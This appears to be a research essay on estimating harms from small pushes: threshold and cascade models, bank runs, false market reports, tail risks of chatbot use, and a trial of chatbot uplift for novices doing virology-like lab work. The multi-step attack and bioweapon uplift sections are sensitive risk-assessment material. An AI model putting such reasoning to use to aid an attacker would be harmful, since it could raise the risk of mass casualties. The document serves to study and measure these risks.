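Together, these features justify more concern about a dominant provider than about a single campaign that buys AI ads or sends AI texts. Such a campaign's messages differ little from the advertising that voters already put up with.

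### Harms that need no threshold

The calculation so far counts only one harm, a changed election result. A covert campaign aimed at a million users in a state where one party leads by 16 points has almost no chance of changing the result, so its expected harm under the formula is near zero. But the campaign has still tried to manipulate a million people. That wrong grows with the number of people targeted, and it doesn't depend on whether any of them changes their vote or how close the race is.

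People who run campaigns seem to recognize this kind of wrong. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a survey of campaign consultants in which only 20% of Republicans, 11% of Democrats and 6% of nonpartisans thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without telling the public. The question concerned hiding how an ad was made, which is milder than hiding that a chatbot is trying to persuade its user.

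People can also lose trust whatever the result, even if no one was persuaded. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily argues that letting politicians dismiss genuine, damaging footage as fake is a greater worry than AI-made media fooling people. The political scientist Sarah Kreps adds that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may end up assuming everything is fake until proven otherwise.

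Geruso and Spears cite research linking narrow margins to lower confidence that an election was honest. In Peru, Sánchez said before the official declaration that he would not recognize a government led by Fujimori, and alleged a serious violation of the electoral process. Colombia's runoff was also close, but the final tally differed from the first in just 0.003% of ballots, according to Reuters' *Colombia national registrar says final count in presidential runoff is nearly identical* (2026). A recount can show whether officials added up the ballots correctly, but not whether a hidden campaign influenced voters.

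Annulling the vote because of that doubt carries its own risks. JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) quotes the Venice Commission's warning that cancellations can breed mistrust and possibly lower turnout in the repeat election. Exaggerated claims about AI's influence can also breed mistrust, because voters who believe that a chatbot chose the winner have little reason to accept the result, even if they are wrong.

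## When can a small push start a bank run, a market crash or a wider cascade?

In the election estimates, switching one person's vote did not change anyone else's. In a riot, a bank run or a market panic, people act partly on what they see others do, so a small push can grow far beyond its direct effect or fade almost at once. The average effect of many such pushes is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the next one.

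### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

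If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

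Crowds also differ by chance. Suppose they form at random, 100 people at a time, in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. By Granovetter's calculation, 37% of crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 to follow. So about half of all crowds produce one rioter or none. Working through the remaining cases gives an average of about 12 rioters per crowd, but fewer than one crowd in ten has between 8 and 16, and in about one in 37 everybody riots.

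Evenly spaced thresholds are a special case, so Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The table shows results for a very large crowd under the same rule, with only the spread of thresholds changing.

| Standard deviation of personal thresholds | Share of the crowd that ends up rioting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 4.0% |
| 12.5 | Nearly 100% |

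The jump comes at a standard deviation of about 12.2, where a small increase adds 96 rioters per hundred people. A researcher who had studied only the crowds in the first three rows would reasonably conclude that a little more variety adds one or two.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at this critical point. Almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the rest fizzled out. Average participation was 25%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across crowds.

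They then made people slightly unreliable, so that each occasionally joined too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of 3%. This made the larger crowds easier to predict. Every crowd of 100 reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually filled the gap by accident. Crowds of 1,000 did so in about 10 rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

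The risk that a deliberate push adds depends on how long the danger lasts. If a large group is ready to riot and its members keep watching one another for long enough, some accident will probably set them off, so an agitator mostly changes the date and adds less risk than the size of the riot suggests. A push adds more risk when the danger would soon pass, as when a bank needs only to survive until Friday evening.

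### Why most pushes die out

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) instead gave each person a limited set of neighbors, and each person switched once a certain fraction of those neighbors had switched. If that fraction is 18%, a single neighbor switching is enough to move someone with five neighbors, where one is 20%, but not someone with six, where one is just under 17%.

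Watts called people who switch after a single neighbor "vulnerable". A push on one person can spread through a large network only if vulnerable people are linked to one another in a cluster that runs through the whole of it. Let *p*ₖ be the share of people with *k* neighbors, *ρ*ₖ the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and *z* the average number of neighbors. The condition for a global cascade, one that reaches a sizable share of even an enormous network, is:

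Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρ*ₖ *p*ₖ > *z*

A cascade can grow only if each vulnerable person it reaches spreads it, on average, to more than one other vulnerable person, which is the same condition that lets an epidemic grow. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a simpler version for networks where everyone has the same threshold, which must be below 1 divided by the average number of neighbors. If people have ten neighbors on average, one person can start a cascade only if people switch when fewer than a tenth of their neighbors have.

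More connections protect a network up to a point, because each neighbor has less influence, but they also make the rare successful cascade bigger. In one of Watts's simulations, with 1,000 people and about six neighbors each, 999 out of 1,000 pushes spread to almost no one and one spread to the entire network. That one cascade raises the average by only about one person per push. Watts stresses that nothing distinguished the push that caused it from the others beforehand, and that a network in this state looks highly stable until such a cascade happens.

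Choosing whom to push matters most in sparse networks, where the best-connected people are much more likely than others to start a global cascade. In dense networks they are little more likely to start one, and since people with an ordinary number of connections are far more numerous, they start most cascades. More variation in people's thresholds makes a network easier to tip, while more unequal numbers of connections make it harder to tip with a random push.

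Watts had little data on how large real cascades are. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) later supplied some in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, which followed the spread of several kinds of online content and products. The vast majority of cascades were tiny and ended within one step of the person who started them. A fabricated rumor will probably end the same way, though many failures don't rule out the one in a thousand that spreads widely.

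### Products and conventions that tip

The economist Brian Arthur studied a slower kind of cascade, in which a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. His 1983 paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Drivers make mixed choices at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone has good reason to use it, and inducements to individual drivers no longer change anything.

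Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example in which buyers choose between two technologies. Half of them initially value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each technology gains 1 point of value for every ten people who have adopted it. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even the buyers who initially preferred B are better off with A, so every later buyer chooses A.

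If buyers of the two types arrive in random order, A's lead moves up or down by one with each adoption. If neither technology starts ahead, each wins half the time, after about 440 adoptions on average. Giving A five adopters before the market opens raises its chance of winning to 26 in 42, or 62%. Giving B five adopters after A's lead has reached 30 has no effect. A small early push therefore has a modest and calculable effect on the odds, even though the result is all or nothing and the push may look insignificant beside the hundreds of later sales.

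Economists disagree about whether this does harm. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who can see a better product coming have ways to avoid getting stuck with a worse one. For example, the better product's owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. They also challenged the most famous case, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at no more than 2 to 6%. Puffert replies that buyers often can't tell early on which technology will turn out better. That is a fair defense of Arthur's mechanism, but it doesn't show how often markets have locked in something much worse.

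Experiments offer cleaner evidence that a small committed group can overturn an established choice. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups. Each round, the software paired people up and paid them if they gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Confederates made up about 15% to 35% of each group.

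Minorities below about a quarter of the group failed, and those at or above it won over most or all of the rest. In one comparison, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. An experimenter who tested only a 15% minority would have seen a small effect and no sign that the threshold was near. But the 25% figure is specific to this task, in which only a stranger's choice mattered and nobody had a stake in the old name. People have more reason to defend a political belief or a religious custom.

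Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game with AI systems in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model settled on shared names without central instruction, and committed minorities could then overturn them. The size of the minority needed varied widely with the model and with how strongly its copies already favored one of the names. So 25% is not a universal threshold for AI agents, and a developer would have to measure the tipping point for each model and task.

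### Why a sound bank can fail

Bank depositors face a harsher version of the drivers' problem, since those who withdraw last may lose their money. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed how this risk can ruin a bank whose investments are good.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank's investments return $1.50 per dollar if it holds them to the end, but only the original dollar if it sells early. It promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw early, the bank pays out $27.50. The remaining $72.50 grows to $108.75, which gives the 75 patient depositors $1.45 each, more than the $1.10 they would get by withdrawing early.

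If all 100 depositors withdraw at once, the bank's $100 covers the full $1.10 for only 90 of them. The next gets the last dollar and the other nine get nothing. A depositor does better by waiting if no more than 72 people withdraw early, and by withdrawing if more do. Expectations of calm or panic are therefore self-fulfilling. Diamond and Dybvig thought almost anything that changed expectations could move depositors from one to the other, including a poor earnings report, a run on another bank or "even sunspots".

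Their model also shows why some defenses work. If the bank announces that it will stop paying after 50 early withdrawals, it will always have enough left to give $1.35 to everyone who waits. Patient depositors then have no reason to run, whatever they expect others to do. But a bank seldom knows how many people will need cash, so a freeze can shut out some who do. Deposit insurance avoids this by guaranteeing payment to everyone. If people believe the guarantee, no run starts and the insurer doesn't have to pay for one. However, insurance may tempt banks to make riskier investments, so Diamond and Dybvig expected regulation to accompany it.

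### A sharp switching point

An assessor has nothing to estimate under a theory in which anything can cause a run. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) narrowed the possible causes by assuming that each person is slightly unsure about the true state of affairs.

One of their examples concerns lenders deciding whether to renew their loans to a project. In a simplified form, the project survives if the share of lenders who pull out is no more than *θ*, a measure of its strength. A lender who renews gets 1 if the project survives and 0 if it fails. A lender who pulls out gets the collateral, worth 0.6. If everyone knows that *θ* is 0.7, the two self-fulfilling outcomes are that everyone renews or that everyone pulls out, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank.

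Now suppose each lender sees *θ* with a small private error. A lender who is undecided between renewing and leaving can't tell whether most others have seen slightly better or worse news. To that lender, every share of lenders leaving is equally likely, so the chance that the project survives is *θ*. Renewing is therefore worth *θ* and leaving is worth 0.6, so lenders switch at 0.6. When the errors are very small, a project with a strength of 0.61 keeps nearly all its lenders, while one at 0.59 loses nearly all of them.

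This makes a cascade similar to an election again, in that the chance that a small push causes a collapse is roughly the density at the harm threshold, here 0.6, times the size of the push. An assessor who knows that a project's strength is about 0.9, which is well above the threshold, can largely disregard small pushes.

There is a single switching point only if lenders' private information is precise enough relative to public information. When public information dominates, several self-fulfilling outcomes can return. Even when there is only one switching point, public news has a disproportionate effect, because each person who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too. In Morris and Shin's basic example, strength again matters on a scale from 0 to 1. If public and private information are equally accurate, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, offsetting bad public news at the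 midpoint takes about 4.7 times as much good private news as it would if people ignored one another.

Advertising prices during the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, offer indirect evidence that public messages matter more when people want to do what others do. Advertisers pay more per viewer there than elsewhere, and those who pay this premium tend to sell things that people prefer to buy when others do. For AI, this suggests that a fake report on a channel everyone watches is more dangerous to a bank than the same words in thousands of private chatbot conversations, even if both persuade the same number of people.

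### Three false reports and the stock market

False reports have visibly moved the whole US stock market three times since 2013. Comparing these cases is useful because AI's role in them differed.

| Date | False report | Move in the S&P 500 index | How long it lasted | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 23, 2013 | Explosions at the White House had injured President Obama | Down about 0.9%, or some $136 billion | Minutes | None in making the report |
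| May 22, 2023 | An explosion near the Pentagon | Down about 0.3% | Minutes | The image was apparently AI-generated |
| April 7, 2025 | President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs | From more than 4% down earlier that morning to more than 3% up | Well under an hour | None known |

In 2013, hackers posted the report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, which traders had good reason to trust. Automated trading programs that read the news probably sped up the fall. The Pentagon image came from accounts with a paid verification badge, one of which posed as a Bloomberg news feed, and the local fire department soon denied it. The tariff report seems to have begun with a garbled version of a television interview with the White House adviser Kevin Hassett. A popular account on X posted it as a headline, and the business channel CNBC aired it before the White House called it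 fake.

The AI-made report caused the smallest move of the three. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the theory better than they fit the idea that realistic fakes are the main danger. The 2013 message was a single sentence of text. It had its effect because of the account that sent it, and generative AI doesn't give an attacker access to such an account. The tariff headline had the largest effect because investors had spent days watching for that news. When Trump actually announced a pause two days later, the index rose 9.5%.

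None of these moves became a cascade. Traders who sold in the panic lost money to those who bought from them, but prices recovered as soon as someone checked the facts. A share price that falls below a company's value attracts buyers. Bank runs are different because a bank that loses deposits may have to sell its investments at a loss, which actually weakens the bank.

Trading halts did not cause the recoveries in 2013 and 2023. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and neither hoax caused a fall close to that size. The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is better evidence that halts can help. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points that day, most of it within minutes. An automatic safeguard paused trading in one key futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the market regained most of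 the loss that afternoon.

A small push could have had a larger effect on the morning of April 7, 2025. The index had already fallen more than 4% before the false headline, so it was within three percentage points of a trading halt. A false report of bad news at that moment could have triggered a halt by causing a much smaller further drop than the 2023 report would have needed to cause.

### Silicon Valley Bank

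The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 crossed a harm threshold. On March 8, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling investments and needed new capital. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and on the morning of March 10 they asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank that day. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit, and many belonged to technology start-ups whose founders and investors knew one another.

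*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that banks already heavily discussed on Twitter lost more of their share value during the crisis, even after allowing for differences in investment losses and uninsured deposits. The link was stronger at banks that were weak on those measures. During the crisis, negative tweets about a bank preceded falls in its share price, especially when they came from members of the start-up community.

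This is good evidence that conversation on Twitter amplified existing weakness, but not as good evidence that Twitter caused the run, since people also tweet more about a bank when they have other reasons to worry. Share prices also don't show whether depositors withdrew their money. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month. Large institutional depositors, rather than crowds of small savers, drove these runs. Most of the 22 survived, largely by borrowing and by paying more for deposits.

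The alarming news was also true, since the bank had lost the money. The bank could have countered a fabricated story by denying it and showing its accounts.

In a February 2025 study, the campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the consultancy Fenimore Harper showed UK bank customers AI-written false claims that their money was unsafe. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% somewhat likely. The organizations estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

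That estimate deserves considerable doubt. It is based on what people said they would do just after reading a claim, before they could look it up or hear the bank's reply. The gap between survey responses and behavior is at least as serious here as in political persuasion, because moving a bank account takes effort. UK deposit insurance also covered £85,000 per person at each bank at the time, so most of these customers had little to lose by staying. However, the survey could also understate the danger, because it measured only the direct response to the rumor, and a run depends on how many more people leave when they see others leaving.

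### Do AI traders follow the herd?

If AI systems made more financial decisions, they might spread panics or dampen them. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. People often ignore their hint and follow the others. The AI traders relied mainly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than the human participants had. When the researchers explicitly told them to maximize profit, however, they herded when it was profitable.

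Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found a compatible result in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. AI traders kept prices close to the asset's real value in an experimental market where human traders regularly create price bubbles. Their strategies also differed less from one another than people's do.

That last finding is the more worrying one. Herding means copying others, but traders can also move together because they run the same model and read the same news, which is called a common shift. Suppose 100 traders each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that 30 or more sell on the same day is about 1 in 40 million. If they all follow one model's decision, the chance is 10%. A herding experiment can miss this risk because no trader is copying another.

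Lopez-Lira (2025) raised this concern in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, noting that models respond alike to similar instructions. How much it matters in practice depends on how many traders use the same model, how differently they instruct it and how much money they control. The experiments also used models now more than a year old, in simple markets with no deposits to withdraw and no loans to repay.

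Granovetter's crowd suggests that a uniform group could look more stable than it is. If all 100 people have a threshold of exactly 25, the first 24 broken windows have no effect, and the 25th brings in everyone at once. Similarly, traders who think alike could make a market calmer on almost every day but more violent on the rare day when the news is bad enough that they all react.

### Measuring fragility

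No one could have predicted which headline would move the market on April 7, 2025, but it was clear that prices were unusually sensitive to tariff news. A bank's vulnerability can likewise be assessed without predicting what will start a run. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) used published accounts to examine which banks would be in trouble if uninsured depositors left. About 10% of US banks had larger unrecognized losses on their investments than Silicon Valley Bank, but only 1% relied more on uninsured deposits. If half of all uninsured depositors withdrew, almost 190 banks might be unable to repay even their insured customers in full.

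Only a handful of banks failed that spring, so a fragile bank won't necessarily fail, but fragility does show where a small push could matter. Fragility is also much easier to measure in a bank, which publishes accounts, than in a crowd or a convention. People's thresholds for joining a riot are hidden, perhaps even from themselves, and Granovetter's example shows that knowing the average threshold isn't enough to predict the outcome.

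Fragility also determines how much harm AI does by making rumors easier to produce, which is the most obvious way it can help someone start a run. Granovetter pointed out that if each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot with one gathering but only a 35% chance with ten. If each rumor likewise had a 10% chance of starting a run, spreading ten rumors instead of one would raise the risk from 10% to 65%.

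But that calculation treats the attempts as independent. Suppose instead that a bank has a 10% chance of being fragile, that any rumor will bring down a fragile bank, and that no rumor can bring down a sound one. The chance of a failure is then 10% whether the attacker spreads one rumor or ten thousand. Repeated rumors about the same bank in the same week are probably closer to this case, while rumors about many banks over several years are closer to independent attempts. An assessor therefore needs to know how many separate chances an attacker gets to find a weak target, which can be far fewer than the number of messages the attacker sends.

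## What do averages hide when only a few people or attempts need to succeed?

Elections and bank runs depend on what many people do, but some harms depend on very few, such as chatbot users already close to a crisis or the one attacker in a thousand who completes every step of a plan. The number of such people can rise sharply while the average across everyone in a study barely changes.

### Small shifts and distant thresholds

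Suppose distress follows a bell curve, and people come to serious harm only if they are more than three standard deviations above the average. About 0.135% of people are above that threshold. If something raises everyone's distress by 0.1 standard deviations, half of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect, the share rises to 0.187%, an increase of 38%.

| Harm threshold, in standard deviations above the average | People past it, per million | After a shift of 0.1 | Extra people | Relative rise |
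|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 184,060 | 25,405 | 16% |
| 2 | 22,750 | 28,717 | 5,967 | 26% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,866 | 516 | 38% |
| 4 | 32 | 48 | 16 | 52% |

The further away the threshold is, the larger the relative rise and the smaller the number of extra people. A reported 52% increase could therefore mean 16 more people in a million. But in the third row's case, a product with 100 million users would have about 52,000 more people past the threshold.

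The election formula applies here too, with people in place of forecasts, and far from the center the result again depends mostly on the choice of curve. A study that reports only an average can't show whether the bell curve still fits three standard deviations from the mean, or whether the people there respond like everyone else.

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the question of why a particular person fell ill from the question of why a population has as many ill people as it does. If everyone has the same exposure, comparing the sick with the healthy reveals only what makes some people more susceptible, not the effect of the exposure. In a country where every adult smoked twenty cigarettes a day, such a comparison would find no link between smoking and lung cancer.

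Rose concluded from this that a health service can either find and protect the people at highest risk or try to lower the whole population's exposure. He worried that the second approach creates a "prevention paradox", which Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes as a policy that is brilliant for the population but only marginally useful to any individual.

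Lead is a good example because researchers have measured its effects at low levels. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies. After adjusting for other differences between the children, it found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.3). A rise from 10 to 20 was associated with a further loss of 1.9 points, and a rise from 20 to 30 with another 1.1.

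Suppose 50 children in a thousand have a level of 30 and the other 950 have a level of 10. Compared with children at a level of 2.4, the 50 have lost a total of 345 points and the 950 have lost a total of 3,705, so treating only the 50 worst cases would leave most of the damage in place.

A loss of 3.9 IQ points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and few parents would notice it in one child. If every child in a population with an average IQ of 100 lost that much, the share below 70, the usual criterion for intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3% to 4.1%. The share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1.2%.

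Counting only the people who cross a threshold can also mislead. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* points out that some estimates of the harm from lead and methylmercury counted a loss of IQ only if it took a child below 70. In the population just described, about 18 children in a thousand would newly fall below 70, and their losses add up to about 71 of the 3,900 points lost by the whole thousand. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the harm lies in crossing the threshold or in the loss itself. With IQ it is mostly the loss, since nothing changes abruptly for a child at an IQ of 70.

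### If everyone has a threshold, is a small dose safe?

Even if each person can tolerate some amount of a poison, any dose, however small, can harm someone when people are already exposed to something that acts in the same way. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) showed why for chemicals that cause cancer, but the mathematics is general.

Let *D* be the existing exposure from every source that acts through the same process, and let *H*(*D*) be the rate of harm at that exposure. A new agent adds a small dose *d*, with a potency of *β* compared with what is already there. The new rate is

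*H*(*D* + *βd*) ≈ *H*(*D*) + *β* × *H*′(*D*) × *d*

where *H*′(*D*) is the slope of the curve at the existing exposure. Unless that slope is zero, the extra harm is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is.

Even a small increase in exposure can push some people past their individual thresholds, as long as those thresholds are spread over a range that includes the existing exposure, because a few people are always just short of theirs. Suppose a million people have thresholds that follow a bell curve, and the existing exposure is two standard deviations below the average threshold. About 22,750 people are already past their thresholds. An extra dose of 0.01 standard deviations pushes another 545 people past theirs, and an extra dose twice as large pushes 1,102, about twice as many.

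Crump and colleagues also calculated how accurate the straight-line prediction is, using models in which a cell becomes cancerous after a series of separate changes. The true cancer rate is at most 0.4% above the prediction if the new agent raises the rate by a tenth, and at most 18% above it if the agent doubles the rate.

The argument fails if existing exposure is below everyone's threshold, because the slope there is zero. It also loses its force if the new agent works through a separate process, because it then has no background to add to. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* argues that most harms other than cancer are of this kind, and that differences in sensitivity between people broaden the curve but don't make it straight. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* leans toward the opposite view, noting that studies of ozone, fine particles,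 lead, secondhand smoke and radiation find no evident threshold in whole populations. Critics of linear extrapolation attribute this to errors in measuring exposure.

The critics are right that variation in people's thresholds isn't enough for a small extra dose to matter. Some people must already be close to their thresholds. If the existing exposure in the example were six standard deviations below the average threshold, thresholds would vary just as much, but the extra dose would affect about one person in 16 billion. The best evidence that some people are close is that others already suffer the same harm from other causes.

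Debt, illness, loneliness and many other pressures bring people to severe distress every day. If heavy chatbot use adds to these pressures, even slightly, it will push some people into crisis. But chatbots might also relieve these pressures, or relieve them for some people and worsen them for others.

### An average of zero

A chatbot that helps most of its users and harms a few can have an average effect of zero. On a 100-point scale of well-being, this would happen if the chatbot raised scores by 0.2 points in 99% of users and lowered them by 19.8 points in the other 1%. A trial that gave the chatbot to 500 people would include about five who got much worse, which might raise the standard deviation of the scores from 20 to only 20.1. To detect this harm, researchers would have to count the people who deteriorated badly in each group, and they would need a far larger trial to distinguish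 a 1% rate of harm from chance.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. The estimate doesn't separate people whose distress the chatbot deepened from people who were already in distress and turned to it for help. If the conversations seriously harmed 1% of these people and helped another 1% equally, the average effect would be zero even though 12,000 people a week were worse off.

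Comparing chatbot users with non-users would help less each year, for the reason Rose gave. Once nearly everyone uses a chatbot, the people who don't are too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison. Experiments that randomly change how the chatbot behaves avoid that problem, but they also need to report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

### Eight steps in a row

The same problem appears when one person has to succeed at every one of several steps. If an attack has eight steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.39% of the time. If help from an AI system raises the chance at each step to 55%, the attack succeeds 0.84% of the time, more than twice as often. A study of any single step would find an improvement of only five percentage points.

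If one success is enough to cause the harm, the number of attempts matters as much as the chance per attempt.

| Independent attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, at 50% per step | At 55% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.84% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 32% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.98% |

AI help increases the risk most in the third row. After only a few attempts the harm is unlikely with or without AI, and after a thousand it is nearly certain even without AI.

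All these figures assume that success at one step is independent of success at the next. But people differ in skill, and skilled people tend to do well at every step. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at 90% of steps and the other half at 10%. The average at each step is still 50%, but an attacker picked at random now completes all eight steps 21.5% of the time, 55 times as often as if the steps were independent. Adding five percentage points to everyone's chances at each step raises this to 33%, which increases the risk by about half rather than doubling it. So when the same people tend to succeed at every step, the starting risk is much higher than multiplying the averages suggests, and uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than without it, multiplies that risk by less.

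Retries have a similar effect. If attackers get three tries at every step, their chance of completing all the steps is 34% when each try has a 50% chance of success and 47% when each try has a 55% chance.

A step that AI doesn't help with matters little if it is about as hard as the others. If the chance of success rises from 50% to 55% on seven steps and stays at 50% on the eighth, the whole chain succeeds 0.76% of the time. If the eighth step instead has a 1% chance of success, the same help raises the chain's chance of success from 0.008% to 0.015%. Even perfect help with the other seven steps could not raise it above 1%. That would still be 128 times the starting risk, so help with the other steps may still be harmful even though the bottleneck limits the danger.

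### A trial with 153 novices

Assessors reason this way most often about biological weapons, and one trial has tested part of the chain in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

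The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without chatbots did (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with them (5.2%). The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be or raising it to more than two and a half times that level. The estimate is this imprecise because only nine people succeeded.

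Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit, with the chatbot group succeeding more often in four of the five. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The chatbot group also finished that task about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks in an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

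They then split four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comparisons are far from independent: anyone who makes a quick start also counts as ahead at every later step. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that chatbots help people get further.

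Multiplying a factor of 1.42 for each of three core tasks would give 2.9 for completing all three. The researchers' own model, which allows for some participants being better at everything, gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Before the trial, they assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the three tasks without chatbots. Multiplying these gives 13%, but the researchers predicted that 18.8% would complete all three because they expected the same people to do well at two of the tasks.

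The researchers checked whether the chatbots had helped some novices a great deal and held others back. In the cell task, the only core task with enough successes to test this, they found no sign that the effect depended on reasoning ability or on earlier experience with biology or chatbots. People who used the chatbots more did no better than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

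The trial doesn't cover every step an attacker would have to complete. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. This could make the success rates higher than they would be in a real attempt. But eight weeks may be too short, and the participants may be less determined than an attacker, which could make the rates too low. The chatbots are also more than a year out of date.

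Few other studies are comparable. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier public studies used written tasks to test whether chatbots help people plan or find information. The few hands-on studies, including three from 2025, had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. AI systems do very well on written biology tests, so a study that used only written tasks would probably have found a larger benefit than novices got in the lab.

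### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

A success rate in a laboratory isn't a probability of harm, so researchers have asked forecasters to connect the two. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several stated abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

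The institute then asked 77 people to predict the novice trial's result before they saw it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the novices would finish the core tasks without chatbots and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. People with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, at 8% and 16%.

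After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said what their estimates would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models had different results. If 25% of participants succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. It would be 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did.

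A fivefold rise in laboratory success therefore roughly doubles the forecast risk. The medians fit a rule quite well in which the risk is a fixed 0.2% plus 0.1% that grows in proportion to novices' success. That rule gives 0.7% for a fivefold rise and 1.2% for a tenfold one. The fixed part makes sense because the forecasts also cover laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, which don't depend on what a novice can do.

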